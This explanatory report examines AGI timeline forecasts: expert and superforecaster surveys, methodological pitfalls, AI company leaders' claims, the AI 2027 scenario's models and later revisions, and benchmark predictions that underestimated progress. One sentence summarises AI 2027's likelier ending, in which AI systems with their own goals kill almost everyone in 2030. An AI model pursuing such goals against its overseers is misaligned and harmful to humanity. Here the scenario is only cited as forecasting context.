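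The LEAP dates for AGI are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. In April and May 2026, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave this an 80% chance. On the assumption that it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, was 2047. If we treat the two expert medians as a single person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it would reach 50% some years later.

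LEAP's target is also demanding, since AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. HLMI is harder in that it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, but easier in that machines only have to beat ordinary workers. LEAP's date is eight years later than the 2042 given in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, but the targets differ, so the gap does not show that experts became more sceptical after 2024.

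A small survey from October 2026 gives much earlier dates than the larger surveys. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was three to five years, although 52.4% also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to outweigh the larger surveys, and a definition that some researchers think existing systems already meet is bound to produce earlier dates than HLMI.

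### Is AGI always twenty years away?

The saying is not true of experts, since the last column of the table ranges from 50 to 18 rather than staying near 20. For most of the period, surveyed experts thought human-level AI was much more than twenty years away, and AI Impacts' respondents have come close to twenty only since 2023.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the median forecast for AGI fell from 38 years away in 2022 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Two years of that 20-year drop were the passage of time, and the other 18 came from respondents giving earlier dates. If experts had always placed AGI the same number of years away, the median date would instead have moved one year later every year. The trend can't be a guide to when AGI will come, because at the same rate the forecast distance would have reached zero in about two years.

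The saying does fit some individuals. Good's forecasts from 1959 to 1970 were all for 16 to 24 years ahead, except for an open-ended one in 1965. But the saying describes the field poorly, and people who use it to dismiss a current forecast of twenty years are relying on a pattern the surveys do not show.

Even a forecaster who said "twenty years" every year could be reasonable. Suppose AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, no matter how many years have passed without it. The chance of going another twenty years without AGI is then 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median arrival date is always twenty years away. The forecaster would still need to defend the assumption that decades without AGI are no reason to lower the 3.4%.

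### How wording changes the date

The largest effect of wording in these surveys is the gap between forecasts for HLMI and forecasts for full automation of labour. This gap appears in each of AI Impacts' last three surveys.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two dates are getting closer, but a government would still plan very differently for one than for the other. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions, so a large gap between versions comes from the questions rather than from differences between the respondents. Since the two targets are nearly the same, at least one of the two answers must be far from what respondents would say after more thought.

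Asking for a year instead of a probability produced earlier dates in 2019 as well as in 2023. In the 2019 survey, researchers asked for the years when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for the chance after 10, 20 and 50 years. One possible reason is that people asked about the next ten years consider what could realistically happen by then, whereas asking for the year of a 50% chance assumes that such a year exists.

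The forecast also depends on choices the analysts make. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes two steps. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so the analyst first fits a smooth curve through them, then combines everybody's curves into a single forecast. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 20%, 30% and 90%, the average is 47% but the median is 30%. One confident person can pull an average a long way, though the effect is usually smaller with hundreds of respondents. AI Impacts averaged the probabilities in its 2016 survey. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same answers for *Forecasting AI Progress*, using the median shape of the curves, the forecast date moved from 2061 to 2058.

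Their curves also rise to 100% eventually, so they cannot represent the view, held by some researchers, that HLMI may never come. In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than HLMI, and a quarter of the 80 who replied said it would never arrive. Leaving out that possibility will tend to make distant forecasts look too confident.

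Some of LEAP's questions ask experts to predict what the panel will say, not what will happen. In one of them, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario, and corrected it after criticism. The two can differ greatly, since an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

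### Who gets asked and who answers

In 2011 James Barrat and Ben Goertzel asked 60 people at a conference on AGI when it would arrive, and nearly half said before 2030. None of the 80 fellows who answered Etzioni in 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and two-thirds thought it would take more than 25 years. Part of the difference arises because Etzioni asked about superintelligence rather than AGI. But people who attend a conference on AGI have usually already decided that it is worth working on, so they are a poor sample of AI researchers in general.

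AI Impacts avoids this by writing to everyone it can reach who has published at leading venues (two at first, six since 2023). But companies at the forefront of AI now publish less at those venues, so the 2024 sample probably includes too few of their researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. If company researchers also expect HLMI sooner, a sample with more of them would give an earlier date, though not necessarily a more accurate one. They know more about unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to work for companies trying to build AGI.

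Most people invited to the surveys do not answer. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and used 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. When Grace (2024) summarized the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI might not have opened the survey. The 15% who answered gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If the other 85% would have said 40%, the figure for everyone invited would be 41.5%.

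To guard against this, AI Impacts pays respondents, sends reminders and describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. These checks make it unlikely that worried researchers account for the results about risk. They are less informative about dates, since a person can expect AGI soon without worrying about it.

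The best evidence on how non-response affected the predicted dates comes from comparing groups of researchers. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the median earlier. In the 2019 survey, respondents had published less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics, though Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying level of bias. The opinions of people who never answered are unknown, so a difference of a few years between two surveys is weak evidence that opinion changed. The fall of 18 years in AI Impacts' median from 2022 to 2024 is harder to explain by non-response, because the invitations and questions changed little, apart from the wider choice of venues.

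### Did missed dates make experts cautious?

Muehlhauser thinks the failed predictions made experts more cautious, at least for a while. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as something that might arrive in the next few decades, and he attributes this partly to the earlier failures. He quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that AI researchers seemed to have learned to guard against exaggerated forecasts like the founders'. Crevier says older researchers realised during the 1970s that their schedule "had been way ahead of reality". The answers to Michie's survey are consistent with this. By 1972 Simon's ten-year predictions had failed, and the median researcher put human-level machines fifty years away, further than in almost any survey since.

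Without surveys from before 1972, however, nobody can tell whether the typical researcher had become more cautious or had never shared Simon's optimism. The silence after 1973 is also ambiguous, because some researchers may have privately kept the same dates but stopped publishing them after early forecasts became embarrassing.

The effect of the missed dates is also hard to separate from the effect of the technical failures behind them. Nilsson recalled that AI researchers turned in the 1970s from general problem solvers to programs for particular specialities, partly because general systems proved "very hard" to build. Researchers who watched their programs fail on larger problems would have had a reason to revise their dates even if Simon had never made a prediction. Not everyone became cautious, since some of the scientists who wrote to Lighthill in 1972 still thought an all-purpose intelligence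 was possible in the 1980s.

Only one study from the recent period directly tests how individuals changed their minds. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues questioned 49 people who had answered AI Impacts in 2016. Their combined median date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the distance grew from 46 years to 57. With so few people, this could easily be chance rather than growing caution. Most of their forecasts also could not have come due within three years, so even a real change would not show that they had learned from a miss.

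After 2022 the surveyed researchers moved sharply the other way. Any caution they had learned from the history of failed predictions was not enough to keep their forecasts from changing once language models improved. But AI Impacts draws a new sample each time, so newcomers to a growing field may have contributed to the change. Some caution may remain in the LEAP panel, whose median expert, according to Portfolio, expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. But experts could disagree with company heads for many reasons unrelated to the earlier failures, including the companies' interest in attracting investment.

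## Company leaders and AI 2027: dates between 2025 and 2030

Around the beginning of 2025, the heads of several AI companies, who were raising and spending billions of dollars to build AGI, said that it was only a few years away. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 put high-level machine intelligence in 2042. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters outside the companies published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI surpasses the best humans at every intellectual task by the end of 2027.

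### What the company heads said

The claims in the table come from three press articles: Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025), Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), and Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Status in October 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), late 2024 | AGI might come in 2025 | End of 2025 | Expired | Goldman |
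| Elon Musk (xAI), before August 2025 | AGI might come as soon as 2025 or 2026 | None, only an earliest date | Cannot expire | Goldman |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), by March 2025 | AGI "could come as early as 2026" | None, only an earliest date | Cannot expire | Barfield |
| Amodei, January 2025 | In two or three years, models that "gradually get better than us at almost everything" | January 2028 | Open | Axios |
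| Altman, January 2025 | The industry would deliver AGI during Donald Trump's new term | January 2029 | Open | Axios, from the *New York Times* |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | AGI is "probably a handful of years away" | About 2030, if a handful is five | Open | Axios |
| Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), April 2025 | AGI "within three to five years" | April 2030 | Open | Goldman |

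Only Altman's first deadline, 2025, has passed, and AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it did not arrive. He had said only that it might, so this miss is less serious than Simon's.

Musk and Amodei each gave an earliest possible year for AGI, so "as soon as 2025" and "as early as 2026" would not be false even if it came in 2040. Few listeners, though, would think the words allowed for a date that late.

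Hassabis gave the clearest target, "a system that's capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can", but the vaguest date. Altman also wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but that statement included no date or test. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". People could also disagree about what his "almost everything" covers.

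Axios complained that "coming in just a few years" is a convenient date, because in a couple of years most people will have forgotten the promise and the speaker can make it again. That is a fair objection to Hassabis's "handful", but a weaker one to what Altman reportedly told Trump, since anyone can check that claim when the presidential term ends.

The next prediction to reach its date is Anthropic's, of AGI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected it to prove clearly wrong by the middle of that year. Redwood was unsure how probable Anthropic considered the prediction, since only some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%. It expected AI in early 2027 to be very useful but well short of AGI, roughly doubling the speed of research engineering at the leading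 companies and usually succeeding at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also predicted AGI by 2027, by which he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. A two-year scorecard of the claims in his *Situational Awareness* listed this prediction as undecided in mid-2026, with 18 months to go. Models were good at coding by then, but nobody had demonstrated one that could do research by itself from start to finish.

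### Dates for coding, office work and AGI

Aschenbrenner's target is narrower than Hassabis's, and people often quote dates for even narrower targets as if they were dates for AGI. In November 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, later AI 2027's lead author, gave 2027 as his median for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. His forecast was for when AI would be able to do this office work, not when employers would adopt it.

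The forecasts connected with AI 2027 use three main targets:

- A **superhuman coder** does any coding task in AI research that a company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.
- An **automated coder** is good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
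- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

A superhuman coder does not have to choose which experiments to run, so it could exist for some time before AGI. In April 2025 Eli Lifland, another author, gave median estimates of 2030 for the coder and 2031 for AGI.

### How AI 2027 reached its date

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024, in a split that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as dramatic. His full-time co-authors on *AI 2027* were Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean worked on the forecasts of computing power and security, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

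AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research through 2026 and has nearly automated coding at the leading American company by early 2027. China steals that company's model. Each generation of AI systems then builds a better one, and they reach superintelligence within about a year. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the two countries keep racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and makes its systems safe.

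The year came from Kokotajlo's judgement, before the group had built a numerical model. When drafting began in January 2024, his median for AGI was 2027. Lifland explained the reasoning in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, in which a system has to notice its mistakes and change its approach. Companies had done little training on such tasks, and he thought that increasing it by a few factors of ten might be enough. He also thought that, if trends continued, AI would master every benchmark he knew of by the end of 2027.

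The numerical forecast came later and served mainly to explain this reasoning. According to Lifland, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the authors made few changes. The model therefore gives the scenario's date less independent support than readers may assume.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two methods to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extends METR's time horizons. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early 2025 could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the task length a superhuman coder must handle was 10 years on METR's kind of test, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half.

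They also had to decide whether doublings would keep taking 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they would, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that they would get slower. The table shows how much this matters. It starts in March 2025, counts 2,000 working hours to a year and leaves out their other adjustments, such as four months to make the coder fast and cheap enough.

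| Time horizon required | Doublings needed | If each takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| Unlimited | Infinitely many | Never | December 2028 |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon then becomes infinite at the end of 2028, and the difficulty of the job hardly affects the forecast. Lifland's estimate of the required horizon is about 80 times Jurkovic's, but it delays the coder's predicted arrival by only about eight months.

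Lifland gave two arguments for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, while going from a 100-year project to a 500-year one requires few. And if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which steady doubling can never achieve. The second argument shows at most that growth has to speed up eventually, not that the speed-up had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right figure. METR's data offered some support, with a doubling time of 3.5 months since 2024 compared with seven months since 2019, but the recent figure depended on few models. Lifland himself called the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with wild disagreement about the horizon required.

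The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has compared AI with human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated scores to the point where AI would match the best people, which they expected around 2026. They then estimated how much more progress it would take to close seven gaps between the test and real projects, such as bigger codebases and vaguer instructions. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch estimated about 75 months for the same gaps.

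Both methods assume that AI will speed up research along the way. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that a programming error had exaggerated this effect and made the model's median date about nine months too early.

The last step, from automated coding to AGI, depends even more on the feedback that Good described, in which machines design better machines. Lifland was very uncertain how this feedback would develop, because each further improvement may be harder to find, but he thought it very plausible that AGI would follow within months or a year. He also expected this last step to be quicker if automated coding arrived early. If coding needs little computing power and few new ideas to automate, the rest of research probably does too.

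### The most likely year and the median

By April 2025 none of the forecasters had 2027 as an overall median. Jurkovic gave 2028 for the superhuman coder, Lifland gave 2030 and FutureSearch gave 2033. Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI to 2028 in February.

AI 2027 could still treat 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 8% in 2029 and 6% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030, and there is an 82% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

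A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that, by the authors' own beliefs, events would falsify their warning "immediately before it is needed". A reply there said that every author had a most likely year of roughly 2027 and gave at least about a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by then. A 20% chance of something so dangerous is reason enough to describe it in detail. But the critic was right about the title, because a reader who sees only "AI 2027" will reasonably take it as a deadline.

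In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared its old most likely year with its new medians. This made the delay look longer than it was. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

### The retreat of 2025 and the reversal of 2026

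OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected a breakthrough, and Goldman wrote that the model "landed with a thud". Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, called it impressive but nowhere near AGI, because it could not keep learning and had no grounded experience of the world. That summer Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". Schmidt, who had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. The researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called AGI overhyped.

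Much of this retreat concerned vocabulary. Altman did not withdraw a date when he criticised the term "AGI", and OpenAI kept building more powerful models. AI 2027 did change its dates, as the AGI medians in the table show. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the group reported only that the medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
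|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Their dates moved later in 2025 for two reasons. Kokotajlo said in November that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the model had also moved the group's median for full coding automation later by roughly three to five years, mainly because the model now better represented AI's effect on research. That part of the change corrected an earlier mistake, so it is weak evidence about whether AI itself had slowed down.

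The reversal in early 2026 came more from events. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of METR's newer measurements, both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release.

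These predictions are demanding. In a discussion below *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked whether the chart meant a 50% chance that, by July 2029, AI could design and program a robot good enough to win a university robotics competition if someone else did the physical work perfectly, and was told that it did.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, gave slightly earlier dates again. The group now preferred, over time horizons, a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that these programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 over their speed without it. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

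The current speed-up is very uncertain, however. METR had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated four times on average, but the group suspected them of exaggerating. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting speed-up of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and a speed-up of four gives autumn 2027. This range is still much narrower than the one the group got from disagreements about time horizons.

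The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so a government-imposed delay would not be evidence against them.

### Grading reality against the scenario

AI 2027 contained many figures that people could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the AI Futures Project published in February 2026, compared them with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

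| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

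The 65% depends on how the forecasters combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so a simple average of all 15 gives 75%. The group averaged within each category first to stop computing power from dominating. The time-horizon result depends even more on which curve is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

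The group then stretched the scenario's remaining events to fit the slower pace. The scenario began in spring 2025 and reached automated coding about 21 months later, around the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, automated coding would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The group expected spending on computers and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so it moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

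By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the same calculation gives an automated coder in mid-2027. But the group had dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been far behind schedule. Dropping them may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

The scenario was less accurate on politics and public opinion. It described China bringing its AI companies together in a national effort by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. They said their biggest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get.

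The scenario's own authors assigned these grades, although they published the individual predictions and results for others to check. Stretching the dates also assumes that the predicted course of events is right and only the timing is wrong. Progress at 75% of the predicted pace in 2026 is good evidence that the authors understood the early part of the scenario. It is much weaker evidence for the sudden acceleration predicted for 2027, because nothing comparable appears in the period they graded.

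### Do near dates serve fundraising?

Barfield points out that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on computers and electricity. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told him that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting thought warnings about danger could serve the same purpose, by suggesting that only the company giving the warning could be trusted with the technology.

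Companies can also gain by not discussing AGI in public. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Goldman that Altman had dismissed the term AGI to escape regulation. He said it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI privately with investors. The term also mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time. If OpenAI's board had declared that the company had achieved AGI, the contract would have restricted Microsoft's access to later technology.

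Self-interest can therefore explain why Altman talked about AGI in January 2025 and why he stopped in August, so his statements deserve little weight as evidence. His self-interest doesn't suggest that AGI is far away, because a company would have the same incentive to promise it soon if the promise were true.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered a less cynical explanation: people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to join companies that invest heavily in them. Company heads may therefore believe what they say and still be a biased sample. Academics are subject to selection effects too. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question concerned methods rather than dates, so someone who expected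 a new method soon could agree and still predict an early date.

Kokotajlo's forecasts are a useful test of the financial explanation. His median forecast was already 2029 before OpenAI hired him in 2022. It fell to 2027 after he joined and was still 2027 in January 2025, months after he had left on bad terms. Working at OpenAI may have influenced him, but a wish to help it raise money cannot explain the forecasts he made before he arrived and after he left.

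In 2021 Lifland put AGI around 2060, partly because he thought the people drawn to AI were biased towards expecting it soon. He moved to 2050 the next year after badly underestimating progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and reached 2031 by April 2025. He attributes an intermediate move, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner.

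FutureSearch was more independent of both the companies and the scenario. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, its forecasters endorsed the method of adding up the gaps after RE-Bench, but their median forecast for a superhuman coder was still more than eight years away. That was three years later than Lifland's forecast, but far sooner than most surveyed researchers expected full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions making such forecasts be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and that outsiders test influential forecasting models as rigorously as climate and economic models.

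## Forecasts that proved too slow, 2021 to 2026

Most of the dates that company heads had given for AGI had not yet passed in October 2026, but many narrower forecasts had come due. These covered test scores, competition results and revenue, which are much easier to check than AGI. On these measures, forecasters more often underestimated AI than overestimated it.

### The MATH contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest to predict the best score AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best program then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for June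 2025. The 2025 figure surprised Steinhardt, who thought most humans would score below 50%.

AI reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years early. The result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, as Steinhardt (2022) noted in *AI forecasting one year in*. Had it come out a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked quite good. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level, predicting 57% when the result was 68%. Their forecast for recognising actions in video was somewhat too low, while their forecast for the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a program still recognises images altered to fool it, was slightly too high.

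Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have made the forecasts too narrow. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that didn't face this limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

Steinhardt made his predictions in July 2022, after this surprise, and did much better. The best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that test. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked his forecasts about level with those of the prediction website Metaculus and ahead of the superforecasters'. He acknowledged that he was judging himself on only two questions.

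### The olympiad gold medal

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people with opposing views tried to change one another's minds about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers also asked for short-term forecasts, and 38 of the 172 questions had answers by 2025. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

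| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the 2.3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, which is only slightly better. The four failures were not independent, because better language models contributed to all four results. A forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 was therefore likely to miss every one.

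Experts may be optimistic about technology in their own field, so their higher numbers do not prove that they understood AI better. Such optimism makes forecasts more accurate when a field advances quickly, but climate technology specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Specialists overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32.

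Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and her colleagues had mentioned a similar finding about political experts but hoped that AI researchers could use the regular trends in their field.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

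Besides HLMI, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay for secondary school. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The 2016 respondents had done well. He counted six milestones they expected too early and six they expected too late. They had put the history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. Only AI's failure so far to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range.

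AI Impacts put the same questions to researchers in the summer of 2022, and their forecasts were much less accurate. By the time Alexander graded them, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Three had happened before the survey began, including poker, which AI had mastered in 2019 and respondents expected in 2027. Respondents might have misread questions about things AI could already do, but about three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that they had thought were four to ten years away.

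It means little that all nine errors were in the same direction, because the earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, and no milestone could yet have been late in 2023. The size of the errors is better evidence, especially for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached.

Alexander suspected that respondents chose an interval that sounded reasonable for the task's difficulty, whatever the year. If they had always said "in six years", the predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, while sticking to their original dates would have meant no shift. The median shift was three years. This habit did no harm in 2016, when the tasks of medium difficulty were five to ten years off, but by 2022 some of them were only months away.

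### FrontierMath, coding and time horizons

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, has collected forecasts since June 2025. One early question was about AI's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The best score at the time was 19%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert expected 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026). Todd, who writes a newsletter on AGI, is a member of the panel.

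Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, has since revised the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a set of 295 main problems and 43 harder ones, so the 94% may not refer to exactly the test the experts had in mind. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of it. Neither point is likely to account for a gap this large. But a forecast for 2030 can prove too low at any time and can't prove too high until the year is over, so a count of failures in 2026 will contain too many underestimates.

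Respondents to an AI Digest survey, forecasting over a shorter period, were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench, the test of fixing software faults, and underestimated it on tests of hacking and operating a computer. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting five, and people who choose to answer such surveys probably follow AI closely.

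Sources give different scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming, so its results need more care. In November and December 2025, the median expert surveyed by LEAP predicted that the best score on the benchmark's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025.

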